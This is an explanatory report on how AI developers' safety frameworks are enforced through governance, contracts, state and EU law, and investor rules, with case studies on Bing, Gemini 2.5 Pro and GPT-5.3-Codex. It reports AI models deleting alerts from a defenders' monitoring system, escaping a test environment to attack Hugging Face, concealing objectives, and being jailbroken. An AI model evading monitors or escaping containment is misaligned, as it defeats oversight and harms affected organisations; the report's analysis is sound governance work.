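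About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so reviewers could find that a Risk Report was late but would not judge whether the model it covered was too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's policy sets no penalty for a breach. The board could reverse a decision or replace the chief executive, but it also approves changes to the policy, which are proposed by the same two people who decide on deployment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes but does not need its agreement. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

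The trust has more power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they can generally elect and remove a majority of directors. A company controlled by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which thezvi considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Ordinary shareholders have little influence. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reports that Anthropic warned them they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

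Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Shareholders who own enough stock can sue directors for failing to do so. In a listed company, the minimum is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware courts give wide discretion to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Members of the public cannot bring this kind of suit, even though the public purpose exists for their benefit.

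In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. One condition was that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. The attorney general therefore has an interest in whether the committee keeps that power, but the condition does not oblige the committee to use it when OpenAI departs from its Preparedness Framework.

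### Contracts and terms of service

Contracts usually restrict the customer more tightly than the developer. Anthropic's data terms for schools, for example, require both parties to obey the laws that apply to them, but also limit how the school and its users may use the service. If a customer breaks the usage rules, the developer can normally suspend the account without going to court. A customer with a complaint has to find a term that the developer has broken, and standard terms for online services commonly cap damages and let the supplier change the product.

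A safety framework becomes part of a contract only if the contract incorporates it or repeats its promises. A hospital could negotiate 30 days' notice before losing access to a model, then sue if the developer gave it none. But it normally could not sue the developer for releasing the model to someone else without a promised classifier. Patients harmed in an attack using the model would not be parties to the contract.

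American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. In February 2026, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, a researcher might have taken a job at Anthropic because of its pledge to pause.

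*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy's old clause about less careful rivals had warned readers that it might. The essay concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more firmly. This fairly explains why people felt misled, but the warning would make a legal claim difficult, because a court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the promise.

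Some of a developer's firmest obligations give it a reason to release models sooner. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity over the next decade at $475 billion, most of which it cannot cancel. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic's suppliers can still insist on payment if it delays a model.

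### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives legal force to a developer's own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must write such a framework, publish it and comply with it.

Developers must also publish a report before or when they release a new model. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* says the report includes a summary of risk assessments, an explanation of the deployment decision and whether outsiders took part in testing. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, also highlighted requirements that developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and confidentially share summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The bill protects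 whistleblowers who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public.

Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A finding that Anthropic had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, particularly with customers who buy from it for its reputation for safety.

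SB 53 lets developers set their own conditions for release. The framework must describe how the developer defines capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. It can therefore remove a requirement and, the next day, release a model that would have violated the old framework, as long as the new one permits the release.

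The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could apply to a company that quietly stopped using a safeguard while telling the public it was still in place. The prohibition gives a company no reason to keep a promise it has openly withdrawn.

It can also be unclear which document the law enforces. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with SB 53. Anthropic published them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Anthropic says the document also explains the tiers it uses to assess capabilities,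 how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the duty to comply. Separate documents let a company explain its wider aims without turning every sentence into a legal obligation, but they also let it keep its more ambitious promises in the document that the state is less able to enforce.

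New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version they later agreed with the governor instead requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework, as California does. It is stricter than California's law on reporting speed and repeat violations. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

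Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which address a practical weakness in the other two laws. Under those laws, an attorney general may not know that a developer has skipped a test or turned off a classifier until an employee reports it. An auditor who can inspect records could find out sooner. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework used to judge the company's conduct. If the framework requires "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to accept the company's idea of what is appropriate or supply another standard.

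### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever those developers have promised. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are in this category. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

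Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Before making a model available, they must determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must first reduce them, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A document by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer and drawn mainly from the code, includes this step as "risk acceptance".

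OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory can revise its safety framework, but if it deletes a safeguard, it must still address the risk. The European Commission can decide that the new framework is inadequate.

If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a model, it can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict the model's availability on the EU market or have the developer withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Its maximum fine in 2026 would therefore be about $138 million, though losing access to the European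 market could cost it far more.

The Act also lets the Commission make a voluntary promise binding. Before it orders a measure, the AI Office can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to add particular safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer could not then drop those safeguards simply by editing its website. However, this would happen only after the Commission had found a problem, and its power covers only the EU market.

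### Deception and injury

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. If a developer advertises that a classifier checks every request but has switched it off for some customers, the claim is false whether or not a safety framework requires the classifier. State attorneys general can usually bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws.

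A promise about the future is harder to challenge as deceptive than a claim about the present. A company deceives people if it promises to withdraw a model after a jailbreak but never intends to. If it meant the promise and later changed its mind, the case for deception is weaker. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can seek an order telling the company to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

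In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the change to information it had already collected. The FTC alleged that the retroactive change was unfair. A developer would be in a somewhat similar position if it dropped a safety promise that had led customers to buy long subscriptions. The analogy is weaker for people who never gave the company money or information.

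People who suffer harm may also sue for negligence. A developer's failure to follow its own framework could help show that it had not taken reasonable care, though courts generally do not treat an internal policy alone as the legal standard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Even a successful lawsuit might not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one.

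### Statements to investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out something important when it took effect. They do not have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Damages depend on how much value the shares lost, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case.

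Investors have a reason to compare what a company tells them about safety with what it does. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its guardrails and trusted-access programmes were designed to block misuse. If the programmes did not exist, or the company had abandoned them before the offering, an investor might have a claim.

But Anthropic also told investors at length how its safeguards might fail. NDTV Profit reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate or that it will identify the capabilities it should restrict. People might get around its classifiers and monitoring, or somebody might disable them by accident. Its customer identity checks vary with how customers buy access.

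A commitment to release a model only after a reassuring test is less useful if the test becomes less reliable. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder for the company to measure. CBS News reports another warning, that models could improve too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

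In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that it might discover new capabilities only after releasing a model, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic. Customers cannot tell from this warning which discoveries would lead Anthropic to withdraw a model.

Detailed warnings make it harder for investors to claim that a company misled them. But in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning about a possible risk can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. A developer that knew its classifier was switched off would therefore risk misleading investors if it warned only that the classifier might fail.

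Investors also have different interests from the people safety commitments protect. If a developer breaks its framework and the extra sales raise its share price, shareholders have no loss to recover and might even prefer the breach. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race towards more autonomous systems, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Securities law can punish the company for misleading investors about that race, but it does not require the company to slow down.

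### Promises to governments and evaluators

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe AI risks, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* recounts. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks, and Meta published its own just before the deadline.

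The leading American developers have therefore kept their promise to publish, but their promise about stopping is in more doubt. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy makes its promises to delay depend on what rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional agreement not to deploy. The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it has changed the threshold rather than broken the promise, and no court or regulator is responsible for settling the question.

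In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Within months, the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. Such tests can give a developer new information, but the agreements did not let the institutes stop a release because of what they found.

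Unlike these agreements, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 is an instruction from the president, but it is weaker than a statute. A president can direct federal agencies by order, but to impose duties on a private company, the government also needs either the company's agreement or a power that Congress has given it. The government relied on export-control powers for the order that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

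On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a company leaves out of its reports. Their influence on a release would depend on what they may inspect, whether they may publish their findings and whether the company must wait for their answer before releasing the model.

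As of late October, Anthropic planned to carry out the pledge but had not yet done so. thezvi interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will host the evaluators but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. thezvi also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be right, since a company selling shares has an incentive to present itself as an ordinary business. Even so, the filing is a poor basis for expecting Anthropic to pause alone.

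Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing it did not put any of these in place. The accord has no legal force, so a company that never appoints an auditor faces political embarrassment at most, and only if someone in government or the press raises the issue.

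### One missing safeguard

Suppose a publicly traded developer sells its models in California, New York and the EU. In its published framework, the developer says it will not release a model rated High in cybersecurity without a safety classifier that blocks requests for working attack code. In February 2027 it rates a new model High, but finds the classifier also blocks many legitimate customers. On 1 March it releases the model without the classifier.

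The consequences depend partly on whether the framework still contains the requirement on 1 March. The right-hand column below is for the case in which the developer's board openly deleted it on 28 February and published its reasons.

| Source of force | Requirement still in the framework | Requirement deleted the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Company governance | Staff can report the breach; the board can reverse the release or discipline executives | No breach, because the board has approved the change |
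| Customer contracts | No claim unless a contract promised the classifier | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Probably no breach of the duty to follow the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Probably no breach of that duty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An audit could reveal the missing classifier | An audit against the new framework might find nothing wrong |
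| EU AI Act | Commission can require safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and seek a fine | Commission can still do all of these if the risk is inadequately controlled |
| Deception law | Action possible if the developer misled consumers about the classifier | Little basis for action if it corrected every earlier claim |
| Securities law | Investors can sue if a false statement about the classifier caused them a loss | Little basis for a claim if it told investors about the change |
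| Voluntary pledges | Criticism from evaluators, governments or the public | The same |

The state laws still make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly, because the developer has to justify the change in public. A company that deletes a safeguard one day before releasing a model will struggle to convince anyone that the two were unrelated. That may be enough to make a developer keep the safeguard if its customers care about its reputation, but it may not be if the developer is short of money or about to lose its lead.

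These laws may also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" can defend its conduct more easily than one that says its classifier must block 95 percent of test attacks, because an attorney general can check whether the classifier meets that figure. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum standards, but it would have to choose them while the technology is changing, and a flawed standard would be harder to correct than a company policy.

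Anthropic itself has asked for laws that go beyond enforcing developers' promises. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that civil penalties would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also argued that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic AI risk unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed. Under such a regime, the government could still block the release even if the developer in the example deleted the classifier from its framework. The regime would also cover the careless rivals that Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its own pledge.

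## Three releases said to have broken a prior commitment

Real disputes are rarely as clear as the example of the missing classifier. A company may plainly break its promise, follow a reading of it that others reject, or make a promise so vague that no release could break it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, likewise warns that the failures "are not all the same kind". Between 2022 and 2026, critics accused Microsoft, Google and OpenAI of breaking commitments with particular releases, and only the accusation against Microsoft comes close to a plain breach.

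### GPT-4 in Bing, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021. In its response to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had set capability levels at which they would review models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would naturally include putting a model into a product such as a search engine. Microsoft added that they had used this process for GPT-4.

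OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft was already testing a Bing chatbot with the public in India the previous November, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, became notorious in February 2023, when it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Windows Central found that testers had similar problems in November.

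That February, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This may well have been true, but Microsoft did not specify in that statement which model people in India were using two years later.

In 2024 the New York Times reported that the Indian test had used GPT-4 and had gone ahead without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the newspaper that GPT-4 was not involved. But according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed after a New Yorker investigation that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

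Madhyamam reports that, according to The New Yorker, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

If that account is right, Microsoft probably broke the rule. It originally defended itself by saying that the model was not GPT-4, not by arguing that a test needed no review. However, the published wording is from about a year after the test, and the rule that applied inside the companies in 2022 may have been different or may have exempted small trials. Microsoft's 2023 statement about GPT-4 could also be literally true if the board reviewed the model after people in India had started using it, though most readers would assume that the review came first.

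OpenAI was the only other party to the arrangement, and it relied on Microsoft for billions of dollars of investment. Users in India did not know which model they were using or that it was supposed to be reviewed, so they could hardly object. Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023, and there is no sign that anyone was penalized for the test in India.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

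At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety measures, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. In Fortune (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed to two other promises Google had made to publish safety reports, one to the White House in 2023 and another when it agreed to follow a code of conduct adopted by the G7 countries.

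Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later, Google published a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests. The card was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a repost of Fortune's reporting. TIME reported that Google took more than a month to publish detailed information on its safety tests.

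That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published the letter, addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In an accompanying statement quoted by TIME, Lord Browne warned that if leading companies treated these commitments as optional, it could lead to a dangerous race to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards. The lawmakers wanted Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing and to publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations (MLex, 2025, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*).

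Google denied breaking any promise, and a spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its defence depended on what counts as a release. Google had labelled the early versions "experimental" and "preview", and described them as a way to collect feedback before a full launch. On this view, full documentation was due when the model became generally available.

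Waiting to publish a report has some merit, because a developer may change a model in response to early users, and a report written on the first day could soon be out of date. Google also acted consistently with its own Frontier Safety Framework, which required an approved safety case before general availability but not before a preview.

But the preview label doesn't change what a user can do with the model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same answers from a preview, and a hospital deciding whether to try the model needs the test results just as much. Google also chose the label. A company could keep a popular model in preview for a year and delay its report for just as long.

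The Seoul text does not resolve the disagreement. It asks companies to assess risks before deploying a model but does not define deployment, and it sets no deadline for publishing information. Even if the lawmakers were right that Google had released the model in March, the late report did not clearly break the promise, though the delay defeated much of its purpose.

A related complaint about government testing has the same problem. Fortune noted that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, but would not say whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google eventually said the institute received the model only after the March release, and that several outside groups, including Apollo Research, had also received it. The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves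 the choice to the company.

No regulator had the power to rule on the lawmakers' complaint. A similar delay would now carry more legal risk because SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the model. A company might still dispute whether a preview counts as a release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Altman described it as the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared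 with 53 percent for its predecessor.

Logged-in users could use the model's cyber abilities by default, though OpenAI monitored them. People who frequently used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

The disputed commitment concerned the use of models by OpenAI's own staff. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

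Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy.

OpenAI had already said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

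#### Which reading fits the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the OpenAI framework in the table column that describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a highly autonomous model might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. The next column lists the required safeguards, and its only condition for the misalignment safeguards is large-scale internal deployment.

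OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. If the danger comes only from models with long-range autonomy, protecting against it achieves little for a model without that autonomy. The second column is also headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is reasonable to read each safeguard together with the risk beside it.

The Midas Project's reading fits the rest of the document better. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of several arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has adequate protection against a misaligned model. If the requirement did not apply to models that lack autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to list a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting it. OpenAI could have used this argument for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have needed to set out the evidence and its limits in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess.

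*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute by a reader with no stake in it, had reached a similar conclusion. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably", which gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity a little support. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

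OpenAI's critics therefore have the better argument about the text, but their reading is still disputed, and the launch was not a clear breach. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the launch. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

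#### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on OpenAI's reading, keeping the commitment depended on correctly judging the model's long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

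Some evidence in the system card points the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one exercise, after setting off too many alarms to finish its task, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the defenders' monitoring system, and deleted the alerts.

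Other results support OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Apollo Research found that it rarely deceived people covertly, although it was better than earlier models at sabotage when testers told it to do so. OpenAI may have been right that the model could not carry out a severe attack alone, but its tests were too weak to show this with much confidence.

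OpenAI had little else to rely on if it was wrong. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only by reviewing the activity afterwards. It conceded that this could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would need to show.

#### The jailbreaks found before launch

OpenAI's protections against misuse by customers received less attention in the dispute, though testers had found serious weaknesses in them. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the system that checks cyber requests and answers, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours.

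OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its testers had found. It expected jailbreaks to be hard to discover, and it expected that it could still catch users who succeeded through monitoring and quickly fix any jailbreaks reported publicly. That may be reasonable, but no particular number of jailbreaks would break a promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Midas Project alleged a breach of the more precise clause about misalignment, even though the jailbreaks were more direct evidence that a safeguard could fail.

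#### What California did

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Around the same time, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building up his office's AI expertise, and the office told OpenAI that it was still watching how the company kept its products safe, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview.

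California's first known formal action followed a different event, in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At the end of September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into that attack and other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

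Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleged in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

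California appears to have made no public finding on the Midas Project's allegation. A court could decide whether OpenAI tested its models recklessly in July without ruling on what the framework required in February. The attack was the kind of event the missing safeguards were supposed to prevent, which makes OpenAI's narrow reading look riskier in hindsight, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards.

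After the attack, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's criteria for Critical, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI had said in February that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but nine months later it had apparently not published a new version.

### Scoring 16 companies

Disputes like these attract attention because something seems to have gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for more systematic evidence by examining eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety.

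The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers. A company received a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later.

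Protection of model weights had the worst results. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports work out at 17. Labelling of AI-generated audio and images had the best results, at 92 percent, although many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may be quite different from what they do. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret gets a zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could also get credit for describing a practice that it does not follow consistently. The researchers used no news reports or leaks, so Microsoft's score could not have reflected the allegations about India.

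The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have tested their models and reported on them anyway. Its relevance to access is limited, because a company could score well for testing and reporting without having agreed to hold back a model that did badly in a test.

Some of the White House commitments were too vague to break. Companies agreed to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", for example, without saying what would be enough. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

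Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A deadline in the Seoul text would have settled much of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one more sentence in OpenAI's table could have done the same for GPT-5.3-Codex. Clearer wording would have helped less with the Bing test, because the people using the chatbot did not know they were talking to GPT-4.

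## Who qualifies for verified access and who can lose it

Applicants for verified access must tell the developer who they are and what they want the model for. They also know which model they are asking for, unlike the people who tried Bing's chatbot in India. OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified access programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has another for the life sciences.

Developers verify users because they often cannot tell from a request alone whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. A safety classifier strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the programmer too. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how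 Anthropic's coding tool refused a request and gave a link to the company's verification programme. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later.

### From application to access

Suppose a hospital learns of a flaw in the software that runs its scanners. Its staff want an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to test whether an attacker could get in. An ordinary model will help them review and patch the software, but may refuse to write the exploit.

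A hospital applies for verified access from the account in which its staff will use the model. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood on 2 December, an owner or administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and business registration number. That person needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

OpenAI has a different route for security researchers who work alone. They must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Without the key, someone who stole an approved researcher's password could also use the model.

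Applicants then describe their security work, and the developer decides which tier they belong in. For a higher tier, the developer may switch off some classifiers for the account or offer a model trained to refuse less. The model can therefore write working code for one customer and refuse the same request from another.

At most organisations, an administrator must then turn the access on for particular staff or projects. This lets the hospital give it to three security analysts and keep the normal safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI's coding app also has a switch that is off by default, so even an approved analyst has to choose the less restricted mode.

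The developer keeps checking participants after approving them. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, so that software can flag possible misuse and people can review the flags. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw their access.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

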